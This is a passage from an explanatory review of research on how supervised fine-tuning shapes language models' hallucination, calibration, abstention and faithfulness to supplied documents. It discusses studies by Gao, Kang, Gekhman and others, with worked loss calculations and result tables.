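*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, reports contradictory results on accuracy. It tests five pairs of base and instruct models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 closed-book questions. In the main table, every instruct model is 8 to 11 points less accurate than its base model. In the breakdown by question set, every instruct model is more accurate. Mistral 7B, for example, goes from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6%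 on TriviaQA. Neither result is therefore safe evidence about accuracy. The only consistent finding across the tables is that tuned models give more wrong answers with very high confidence, which is a loss of calibration.

### A supplied text against the model's memory

Many people use language models with documents. They paste in a report, or the software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). In both cases, a truthful answer depends on whether the model uses the text it was given.

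SFT did not clearly improve GPT-3's performance on standard reading tests. Ouyang and colleagues scored each model's answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers. They tested the models both with no sample questions in the prompt and with a few.

| Test (175-billion-parameter models) | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, no samples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
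| SQuAD 2.0, with samples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no samples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with samples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, no samples | 42.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| QuAC, with samples | 45.4 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

The steep fall on DROP, which tests counting and comparison within a passage, disappears when the prompt includes examples. The SFT-only model had probably kept the ability but was answering in the wrong form, for instance with a full sentence where the test required two words. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions whose answers are not in the passage, a loss of about four points remains even with examples. QuAC, a test of conversational questions, shows a small gain with or without examples. Raters found far less invention in the SFT-only model's answers, but some of its reading scores rose and others fell.

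Ordinary reading tests are limited as evidence of faithfulness because a model can sometimes answer correctly without reading the passage, as when the passage states that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers therefore use passages that conflict with the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. NQ-Swap, one of the tests in Hong and colleagues' leaderboard, replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name of the same kind. A faithful model gives the substituted name, while a model that relies on its parametric knowledge gives the original.

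In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal and colleagues examined conflicts of this kind and found that a model's reliance on the supplied text first rises and then falls during instruction tuning. The paper is named after this effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises the cause as the large share of training examples whose answers the model already knows. These examples strengthen the model's habit of answering from memory, even when a text is supplied.

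The training loss helps to explain why the rise comes first. Some examples require the text, as when a passage describes a small company and the question asks who runs it, while others could be answered from the model's memory. Suppose a dataset has 30 examples that require the text and 70 that don't, and the model starts by giving the right token a probability p of 0.1 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. Each example pushes the right token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the first group contributes 30 × 0.9 = 27 units of push and the second contributes 70 × 0.3 = 21. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model to use the text.

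Later the model has learned to find answers in the text, and the probabilities have risen to, say, 0.95 and 0.9. The essential examples now contribute 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 units and the redundant ones 70 × 0.1 = 7. Most of the remaining push comes from examples in which recalling the fact works as well as reading it, so training also strengthens recall. This does no harm while text and memory agree. When they conflict, the strengthened memory wins more often than it did midway through training. (The numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and real training affects the two routes in less tidy ways.)

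If this explanation is right, the makeup of the instruction dataset should matter a great deal, and there is evidence that it does. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) scored the examples in three instruction datasets by how much each response depended on the supplied context, and found that strongly dependent examples were rare in all three. A model trained on such data could learn that the context seldom matters much. The paper proposes keeping the data but marking the context-dependent examples, so that the model can learn to treat them differently. This improved results on tasks that require using the context. On the harder tests, the gain was larger for datasets that had more context-dependent conversations to begin with.

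### When the user is mistaken

A model that is faithful to the prompt will repeat the user's error when the prompt contains a false belief. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no hard evidence, but it also offered theories from unnamed experts, such as that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state. Ouyang and colleagues attributed such answers to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

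Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured this kind of deference across three model families. They took 3,462 facts, invented a false alternative for each, and expressed it in 19 ways. A prompt might state flatly that London is the capital of France, attribute the belief to the user's brother, or cite a reference work. Next came two yes-or-no questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. The researchers counted a model as following the false belief only if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and as keeping to its knowledge only if it did the reverse. Their measure is

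context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of cases in which the model followed the belief and M the number in which it kept to the fact. If a model follows 300 false beliefs, resists 500 and contradicts itself on 200, its rate is 300/800, or 37.5%. Du and colleagues left out any fact that a model got wrong without the misleading prompt, so a high rate means that the model abandoned something it could otherwise answer correctly.

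Instruct models mostly agreed with the false beliefs about as often as their base models, or less often. The notable exception was Qwen3 8B, whose instruct version agreed 18.1% more than the base model did. Averaged over all models, false beliefs were unusually persuasive when worded as commands such as "Remember that…", formal statements or appeals to authority, and unusually weak when worded as tentative statements or reports of somebody else's belief.

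Du and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to pay more attention to instructions and demonstrations in the prompt. This is an odd explanation for the result, since more attention to the prompt would seem to make a model more likely to accept the user's claims. Context-parametric inversion fits the result better, because a model that relies more on memory will resist false claims. But the instruct models in this study had been through different later training stages, which could also have taught them to correct users.

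A lower rate is good only when the user is wrong. The study tested only false beliefs, so resistance always gave the true answer. But when a user writes that their company has moved its head office, the user almost certainly knows better than the model, and a model that resists is out of date. Relying on memory can therefore keep a model from repeating a user's misconception, but it can also lead the model to ignore a correct, newer document. A benchmark that includes only one of these situations will count this reliance as either an improvement or a fault, depending on which one it includes.

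### Training on faithful examples

Developers who want a model to rely on supplied documents can start by removing unfaithful examples from the SFT data. These examples pair a passage with a target response that contains something the passage does not support. The loss does not measure whether the passage supports the response, so training on these examples makes unsupported additions more likely. Both people and machines produce unfaithful examples. For the unemployment report described above, the contractor's demonstration gave the earlier number of jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000.

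*Listen to the Context* (2025) identified which parts of the instruction data most affected how well ClimateGPT, a language model for questions about the climate, kept to retrieved documents. Examples with a supplied text and a faithful response helped, even though they did not come from a retrieval system, and avoiding unfaithful examples was crucial. A new version based on these findings, ClimateGPT Faithful+, raised faithfulness from 30% to 57% on an automatic measure, which still leaves much unsupported content. A second measure and an additional task confirmed the improvement. This is among the stronger evidence that the choice of SFT examples can reduce hallucination, because it compares versions of one model and traces the effect to particular parts of the data.

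Discarding examples also leaves less training data. The same paper proposes searching for passages that support each claim in an unfaithful response and adding them to the prompt, which would make the example usable.

A second approach is to add examples in which the passage deliberately contradicts what the model remembers and the target response follows the passage. The model can then lower its loss only by using the passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses a dataset of this kind, ConFiQA, citing earlier evidence that such examples make a model rely less on its weights and more on the text.

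Both approaches have side effects if taken too far. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained Vicuna 7B further on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following general instructions fell by 37.9%. Such training also makes responses much shorter, but the scores still fell considerably when the researchers compared responses of similar length.

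*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that adding more passages on the subject to fine-tuning examples improved the accuracy of Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, when they were later given a supporting passage. It generally reduced their accuracy when they were given no passage or one that contradicted the correct answer. This pattern held across health, economics, law and psychology.

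In these experiments SFT made models rely more on the text, whereas in Goyal and colleagues' work ordinary instruction data eventually made them rely more on memory. The results are compatible because the effect of SFT on faithfulness depends on the training examples, which differed. SFT strengthens whichever source of answers the examples reward.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Studies disagree partly because they count different kinds of error. Models often invent details in a summary because they fail to do the task, which SFT corrects directly. A wrong answer to a closed-book question may come from a fact missing from the weights, which learning to follow instructions cannot supply. The largest measured benefit, the fall from 41.4% to 7.8% in the SFT-only InstructGPT, is consistent with this explanation because it concerns supplied texts.

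The benchmarks also score abstentions differently. Ouyang and colleagues let models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, so a noncommittal reply could count as true. Hong and colleagues used a version in which the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers, so it cannot abstain. On PopQA and TriviaQA, an abstention counts as a wrong answer. A model that becomes more cautious after SFT can therefore score higher on TruthfulQA with written answers and lower on PopQA and TriviaQA, without any change in its knowledge.

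Another difficulty is that developers train "instruct models" in different ways. Zephyr went through SFT and then DPO, while InstructGPT went through SFT and then RL. RL raised InstructGPT's share of answers that were both true and informative, but by OpenAI's figures it also increased how often the model made things up. When Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B after each stage, they found that DPO increased both supported claims and refusals, and that RL further raised the share of claims that were supported. Comparing the final OLMo model with its base would therefore attribute to "instruction tuning" gains that came after SFT.

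Later training can also make models less truthful. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models trained to write out long chains of reasoning with counterparts without this training. The reasoning models hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks, one of which was TruthfulQA. Some of them, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained with large-scale RL. The smaller R1-Distill models instead learned to reason through SFT on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written, and they also hallucinated more than the ordinary instruct models they were compared with. So two models that both learned from supervised examples can differ widely in how often they state falsehoods, depending on what those examples taught them to imitate.

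## Why can imitating correct answers teach a model to guess?

The writer of a target response usually knows things that the model has not learned. SFT trains the model to imitate the response anyway. Even if every target response is true, the model can therefore learn to make plausible claims when it lacks the facts, and to state them as confidently as the writer stated what they knew.

### The writer's knowledge and the model's

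The researcher Leo Gao made this argument in 2021 about behavior cloning, which means training a model to reproduce what human experts did. SFT is one form of it. Suppose an expert has plenty of common sense and rarely needs to ask a clarifying question. A model that imitates the expert will ask just as rarely, although it has less common sense and needs to ask more often. When it doesn't ask a question it should have, it has to guess the missing information, and it then acts as confidently as an expert who had it.

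Gao's reasoning uses a basic rule of probability:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is a response, and h is a piece of information that the writer had and the model lacks, such as the year a bridge opened. P(h) is the probability the model assigns to each possible value of h, and P(x | h) is the probability that a writer who knew that value would write x. Adding up P(x | h)P(h) over all possible values of h gives P(x), the probability that a good imitator assigns to the response. Drawing a response from P(x) is the same as picking a value of h at random with probability P(h), then writing what someone who knew that value would write.

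Suppose that the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1931, 0.3 to 1932 and 0.2 to 1933. Suppose also that writers who know the year state it without hedging 98% of the time and express doubt the other 2%.

| Response x | P(x \| 1931) | P(x \| 1932) | P(x \| 1933) | P(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.490 |
| "It opened in 1932." | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.294 |
| "It opened in 1933." | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.196 |
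| "I'm not sure." | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

The model is quite uncertain about the year, but it will express doubt only 2% of the time, because that is how often well-informed writers did. The bottom row would be the same if the model had no information about the year. If the bridge opened in 1931, the model will name a wrong year 49% of the time, in the same flat sentence a historian would use. Its estimates for the three years may be reasonable, but a reader who sees one answer can't tell that there were others.

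Developers could in principle avoid the problem by putting everything the writer knew into the prompt. Gao considered this impractical because people rely on a great deal of knowledge that they never write down. If the developers leave something out, the model guesses without indicating that anything is missing. A difference in ability between the writer and the model has the same effect. A writer who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model that is worse at arithmetic will learn to use one equally seldom and will get more sums wrong.

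Gao also pointed out that pretraining is imitation too, so a base model imitates in the same way when a prompt gives it a pattern to continue. SFT therefore does not introduce this kind of guessing, but it trains the model on a narrower kind of text, in which nearly every question gets an answer.

### Questions that depend on memory

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed three reasons why false answers were hard to fix (OpenAI, 2022). One was that the ideal response depends on what the model knows, while supervised training uses responses based on what the demonstrator knows. John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, developed this argument in a talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

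As The Decoder reported, Schulman compared what a model learns in pretraining to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains this fact, the model learns to answer from the graph. Another example might pair a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. If the graph doesn't contain this fact, training still raises the probability of that answer, and the model learns to guess a title when the graph lacks the right one.

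In an essay, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument and limited it to requests that a model has to answer from parametric knowledge. When a user supplies a text, the model can find the answer there, and in creative writing there is no fact to get wrong. If the model knows the answer to a training question, SFT strengthens a useful connection. If it doesn't, it may memorise that question and answer, which Goldberg thought harmless but not very useful. But developers want the model to generalise, and if it generalises from answering questions without knowing the answers, it learns to make things up.

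Goldberg concluded that supervised training could not produce truthful answers to such questions and that developers had to use RL. This conclusion goes further than the argument supports, because it assumes that developers can't find out what a model knows. They can't read it from the weights, but they can question the model before training and write the target responses accordingly. It also takes an experiment to find out whether a model memorises its unknown examples or generalises from them.

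### When the writer knows less

The same reasoning predicts the opposite fault in a model that knows more than the writer. If a contractor doesn't know an answer and writes "I don't know", SFT makes the model more likely to give that response even when it could have answered. In Gao's version, the model learns to collect information it doesn't need and then ignore it, and so makes decisions as poor as the expert's. Gao considered this less dangerous than false confidence, but noted that it wastes resources and can lead people to underestimate what the model can do.

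One dataset can teach a model to guess on some subjects and withhold answers on others, because the writer may know more than the model about medicine, for example, and less about football. The same is true when the writer is another model. Goldberg warned in 2023 that open models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models would make up answers when only OpenAI's models had learned the facts. They might also abstain on questions that they could answer and OpenAI's models could not. Schulman predicted that small models trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was, would hallucinate more often.

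Copying answers from larger models is now the normal way to build an instruction dataset. The larger model probably knows more than the model being trained on most subjects, so guessing is likely to be the more common fault.

### A birthday the model does not know

The loss function used in SFT explains why a model stops answering "I don't know". Suppose that an instruction dataset asks for the birthdays of many obscure people, the target is always a date, and the model has no information about any of these people. For simplicity, assume that each response is a single token and that birthdays are spread evenly over a 365-day year.

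The loss on each question is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct date. With nothing to favor one date over another, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving each a probability of 1/365:

−ln(1/365) = ln 365 ≈ 5.90

Now suppose that it reserves a probability u for "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates. Each date gets (1 − u)/365, and the loss becomes

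ln 365 − ln(1 − u)

If u, the probability of "I don't know", is 0.5, the loss is 6.59. The loss falls with u, to a minimum of 5.90 when u is zero. Each training step lowers the score of "I don't know" in proportion to u, so the push weakens as the response becomes rarer, and its probability approaches zero without reaching it. By this measure, "I don't know" is worse than a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model guesses in answer to 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, it will give about 3 correct dates and 997 false ones.

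The model can get below 5.90 on its training questions by memorising the dates, but that doesn't help it with anyone new. Changing the target responses does change what it learns to do with a new person:

| Targets for unknown birthdays | Best response without information | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| always a date | every date equally likely, never "I don't know" | 5.90 |
| a date for four in five, "I don't know" for the rest, chosen at random | "I don't know" one time in five, otherwise a random date | 5.22 |
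| always "I don't know" | always "I don't know" | 0 |

The probabilities inside the model can still reveal a guess. Two dates might read alike as answers even though the model gave one a probability of 1/365 and the other 0.95. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models trained on synthetic biographies spread their probability more widely, and gave less of it to their top choice, for people who were not in the training data. Software with access to the probabilities could therefore detect some guesses.

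### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether fine-tuned models behave as this calculation suggests. They call a question unfamiliar if it calls for knowledge that the base model lacks, and they define the "blind guess" as the best response to all such questions at once:

P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P(y), sᵢ)

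The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. For each one, sᵢ is the target response (or, in RL, the reward function), and L is the loss. "Argmin" gives the probability distribution P over responses y that minimizes the total loss. The question does not appear on the right-hand side, so the same distribution applies to every unfamiliar question. In SFT, the blind guess gives each target response a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples, as in the birthday table. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would learn this distribution during training and fall back on it when later asked an unfamiliar question.

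They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. To measure familiarity, they tested the base model on the questions before fine-tuning. A question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. A question from TriviaQA counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. These criteria are loose, and the base model answered some "unfamiliar" TriviaQA questions correctly in several of the 12 samples.

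Researchers trained two models on MMLU. For familiar questions, the correct letters in both training sets were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For unfamiliar questions, one training set also had an even spread, while the other had B as the answer to half the questions and C as the answer to the rest. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even spread moved towards giving each letter a probability of 25%, and the other moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C. B and C were no more likely than A and D to be correct on the test questions, so the preference must have come from the unfamiliar training examples, the only difference between the two models.

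On TriviaQA they trained three models, which differed in where "I don't know" appeared in the training data.

| Targets for familiar questions | Targets for unfamiliar questions | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| correct answer | correct answer | more and more wrong answers |
| correct answer | "I don't know" | more and more "I don't know" |
| a random mix of correct answers and "I don't know" | the same random mix | "I don't know" at much the same rate throughout |

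The model in the top row was trained only on true answers, yet it answered unfamiliar questions wrongly instead of abstaining. The frequency of "I don't know" in training can't explain the middle row's success, because the bottom row's training set contained equally many examples of it. The model's abstentions matched the gaps in its knowledge only when the "I don't know" labels in its training data did too. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B.

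This is good evidence that the targets of unfamiliar examples control what a model does when it doesn't know, but weaker evidence that SFT makes guessing more common. By definition, the base model already answered most of the unfamiliar TriviaQA questions wrongly when it had sample questions to follow. Training on correct answers preserved that behavior, but the experiments don't show that training made it worse.

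The middle row also goes against Goldberg's claim that developers need RL. After the researchers measured what the model knew, SFT alone taught it to abstain on much of what it didn't know. This approach is easier with short trivia answers than with long responses that mix known and unknown facts.

### Guessing under reinforcement learning

Imitation is not the only cause of guessing. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained with rewards may also guess, depending on how its answers are scored. They continued training with RL on both tests and compared two scoring schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other.

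If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

A random guess among four letters is right a quarter of the time, so it earns −1.75.

| Reward for abstaining | Average reward for a random guess on MMLU | Behavior on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.75 | increasingly random guesses |
| 0 | −1.75 | increasing abstention |

If abstaining earns the same reward as a wrong answer, guessing can only raise the expected reward. If abstaining earns 0, answering is better only when q, the probability of a correct answer, is above 0.6, so the best policy is to decline even some questions that the model would get right half the time. Goldberg's argument that RL, unlike SFT, doesn't actively encourage a model to make things up therefore holds only if the reward for abstaining is higher than the expected reward for guessing.

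RL also depended on SFT, because a model that never produces "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, as Goldberg had pointed out. Kang and colleagues therefore started from models that had learned through SFT to abstain about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA.

The same weakness can affect the reward. Checking every claim in a long answer during RL is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. A reward model learned to approve answers it couldn't check if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct, and to reject them if all were incorrect.

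When a reward model gives false claims high scores, RL trains the language model to produce more of them, which does more harm than giving true claims low scores. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on text written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. When Llama 2 7B writes about an unfamiliar person, most of the claims are false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. For comparison, they trained another reward model on text by GPT-3.5, which contained true claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B. They measured the average share of true claims in short biographies and in plot summaries of books and films.

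| Llama 2 7B after | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on its own text | 64% | 80% |

The model in the bottom row produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so it didn't reduce errors just by giving less information. Its answers on obscure subjects did become vaguer. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. After RL, the model described a series of short films with puppets, which is nearly right, since it was a television puppet show. However, the same automatic tool, FActScore, supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect that tool's errors.

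### Where the invented details come from

When a model guesses in an ordinary response, rather than choosing a letter on MMLU, its guess may include names, dates and places. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, traced many such details to the instruction dataset. They fine-tuned several base models on datasets such as Alpaca and LIMA and had four experts mark phrases in the responses that were false or did not help answer the question. About 72% of the marked phrases also occurred in the training data. About 89% of the tokens in the marked phrases differed from the base model's most likely token at that point, which suggests that fine-tuning had introduced them.

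The experts then read the training examples that contained the phrases. Often the model seemed to have taken its wording from an example about a similar idea. When one model was asked for the largest and shortest words in English, part of its answer came from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Another model was asked what causes the northern lights and replied with places to see them, which it had taken from a training example on that subject.

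In a larger sample from Llama 2 7B, the reviewers attributed 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases to related training examples when training had changed all the weights. They attributed 13.9% of 500 phrases to such examples when the model was trained with LoRA. Kang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and their models still learned to guess, so LoRA may prevent a model from copying details without preventing it from guessing.

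These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because many phrases and words will occur somewhere in a large dataset by chance. For one Alpaca-trained model, a string search found 81% of the words that began with a strongly altered token, but that count did not separate true statements from false ones. Reviewers used their judgment to attribute phrases to particular examples, and Ghosh and colleagues give no comparable figure for correct phrases. They also tried rewording questions to avoid the idea shared with the suspected example. Replacing a word related to "creation" with "credited" led to a correct answer in one case, but other attempts failed.

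If the attributions are broadly right, a model that guesses at a fact in a long answer still uses the subject of the question to choose among details it has seen. Fine-tuning may weaken this use of the subject. *PRISM* (2026) cites work by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that training on poorly stored facts can suppress subject-specific cues. The model then gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has relevant knowledge.

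Models also imitate the length of the target responses. The LIMA dataset consists largely of long, detailed answers, and Ghosh and colleagues found that a model trained on it often started correctly and then invented facts to keep going. They had GPT-4 shorten the answers and trained a second model on them. The second model hallucinated less and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, but lower for depth. Part of the gain in accuracy arises because a shorter answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Shortening also doesn't help when the model knows little about the topic. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on full answers went through them one by one and traced Idaho to the Idaho potato. The model trained on shortened answers wrote only a few sentences, but they also contained errors.

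### General instruction data and larger models

Kang and colleagues trained each model for a single narrow task, so their results might not have carried over to general instruction data. Becker and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on a collection of varied, human-written conversations, using the base model Qwen 3 4B. They prepared three versions of the training data, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals to the same prompts. The versions differed in whether the base model could recall the factual claims in the ordinary answers. They then asked each model for 500 biographies. The figures for false claims in the table are calculated from the other figures.

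| Known share of factual claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 5,700 |

All three models had seen 302 refusals, but two of them almost never refused. The blind guess explains this. When the ordinary answers contain only facts the model knows, it mostly sees refusals where it lacks knowledge. When half the claims in those answers are unknown to it, it mostly sees confident statements there instead. The cautious model was more accurate but made about 1,600 fewer true claims than the model trained on the even mix. The average length of the training answers also varied, from 12.6 to 16.5 claims, which Becker and colleagues did not control.

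None of these studies tested a model near the size of today's strongest systems. Kang and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, and Ghosh and colleagues ran only some of their experiments at 70 billion. A larger model stores more facts, so fewer target responses should go beyond its knowledge. It is unclear how much that helps, because Calderon and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often failed to recall facts they had stored. One untested possibility is that SFT treats a fact the model can't recall like one it never learned, in which case even a very knowledgeable model could learn to guess from true answers.

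Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, since imitation never rewards a model for matching its confidence to its own knowledge. But a model that knows more than the people who wrote its training answers should tend to withhold knowledge more and guess less. Later training could also change the outcome. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the effect of their training data persists after preference optimisation and RL, and they could not examine the SFT stage of the official Qwen 3 model because its developer has not released the data.

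The imitation argument concerns questions a model can't answer, and it doesn't explain well why SFT can also make a model forget facts it knew before. Kaplan and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting depended on how closely the names in the new facts resembled names the model already knew. If a general habit of answering were the cause, the damage should be similar whatever the names.

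## What happens when the training data contain facts the model does not know?

When a model learns new facts during SFT, it gets worse at recalling facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by varying how many unfamiliar facts the training data contained. Most of the decline came late in training, once the model had begun to learn those facts.

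### Sorting facts by repeated questioning

Gekhman and colleagues used the base model PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google language model. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To estimate what the model knew, they asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four sample questions and answers. Each time, they recorded one answer generated by always picking the most likely next token and 16 answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities. This gave them 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

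| Category | Rule | Example question and correct answer | What the model answered | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | top answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | top answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | sometimes Belmopan, sometimes Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | top answer never right, random draws sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | top answers included film director and actor; random draws included journalist | 17% |
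| Unknown | never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

An answer counted as right only if it matched the expected wording exactly. The researchers checked 100 answers that didn't match and found that 90 were wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases or differed from the expected answer in how specific they were. The Unknown label was also mostly accurate, since no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

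### Slow to learn, then harmful

Every training set had 6,142 questions with correct answers, covering the same 12 kinds of fact, such as where someone was born or who someone married. The sets differed only in their share of Unknown facts, which ranged from none to all. Gekhman and colleagues trained each model for 50 epochs, by which point it answered all its training questions correctly. They also tested each model with early stopping, using the version from the epoch where it scored best on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. The test questions were about people, places and works that did not appear in the training data.

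Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, however long training lasted. This didn't prove that Unknown facts do harm, because each one had replaced a fact the model knew. The researchers therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each training set and trained new models on what remained. At early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained with Unknown examples were clearly less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the Unknown share. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50.

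The model learned the Unknown examples slowly, which fits the timing of the decline in test accuracy. At early stopping, it answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Test accuracy then fell as it learned the rest of the Unknown examples.

The damage also spread to kinds of fact that were absent from training. The researchers tested the models on seven of these, such as who founded an organization or who wrote a book, after excluding any that were too close to the training questions, as place of death is to place of birth. The pattern was the same but weaker. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds of fact in the training data. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make a model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned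 to answer without relying on what it knows, although later work points to a different cause.

### The size of the effect

A simple formula describes most of the variation in accuracy across the training sets and epochs:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/N − 8.3 × U/N

N is the number of examples in the training set, and K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. K/N and U/N are both shares of the whole training set. If half the examples are Known and the model has learned all of them, K/N is 0.5.

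For a training set that is half known and half Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned only the known half. When the model has learned the Unknown half too, the formula subtracts 4.15 and gives 36.4%. Gekhman and colleagues also measured accuracy directly for this mixture.

| State of the model | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Known half learned (measured at early stopping) | 40.6% | 43.0% |
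| Everything learned (measured after 50 epochs) | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Drop | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |

The formula underestimates accuracy by about 2.4 points in both states, but it predicts the drop correctly. For kinds of fact absent from training, the two coefficients shrink to 3.2 and −3.0, so learning the Unknown half lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points.

About a third of the test questions were Unknown, and the models got almost none of those right at any stage. The overall drop of 4.2 points therefore comes from the other two thirds, where the models lost about 6 in every 100 questions that the base model had some ability to answer.

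The formula alone can't show that the Unknown examples caused the drop, because models learn them late, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of long training. The filtered training sets provide stronger evidence, since models trained on known facts for just as long hardly declined.

### Why partly known facts made the best examples

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the facts a model knows best make the best training examples, as one might expect if unknown facts are harmful. They compared training sets drawn from a single category with one that had the natural mix of all four. The table gives the percentage of test questions the models answered correctly.

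| Facts in the training set | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

Fine-tuning on Unknown facts alone did the most damage. The base model had answered all the HighlyKnown questions correctly under every prompt, but after 50 epochs of this training it got only 55.8% of them right. At early stopping, it still got 95.6% right.

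Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy. At early stopping, it was 3.1 points higher than with HighlyKnown facts. About four fifths of that difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% compared with 60.1%. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was almost the same for both.

The way SFT adjusts a model may explain this result. The base model already gives "Ernest Holmes" a high probability, so training on that answer changes little. For the capital of Toledo District, the right answer competes with Belmopan, and training has to make the right answer more probable. This kind of training seems to help with other facts that the model recalls unreliably. The experiment shows the benefit but doesn't test this explanation.

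With early stopping, the natural mix did as well as a training set made up entirely of MaybeKnown facts, though the mix lost 1.7 points by the fiftieth epoch. All five training sets used the same question format, so the differences between them are also evidence against the view that SFT teaches only format and style.

### Popular and obscure facts

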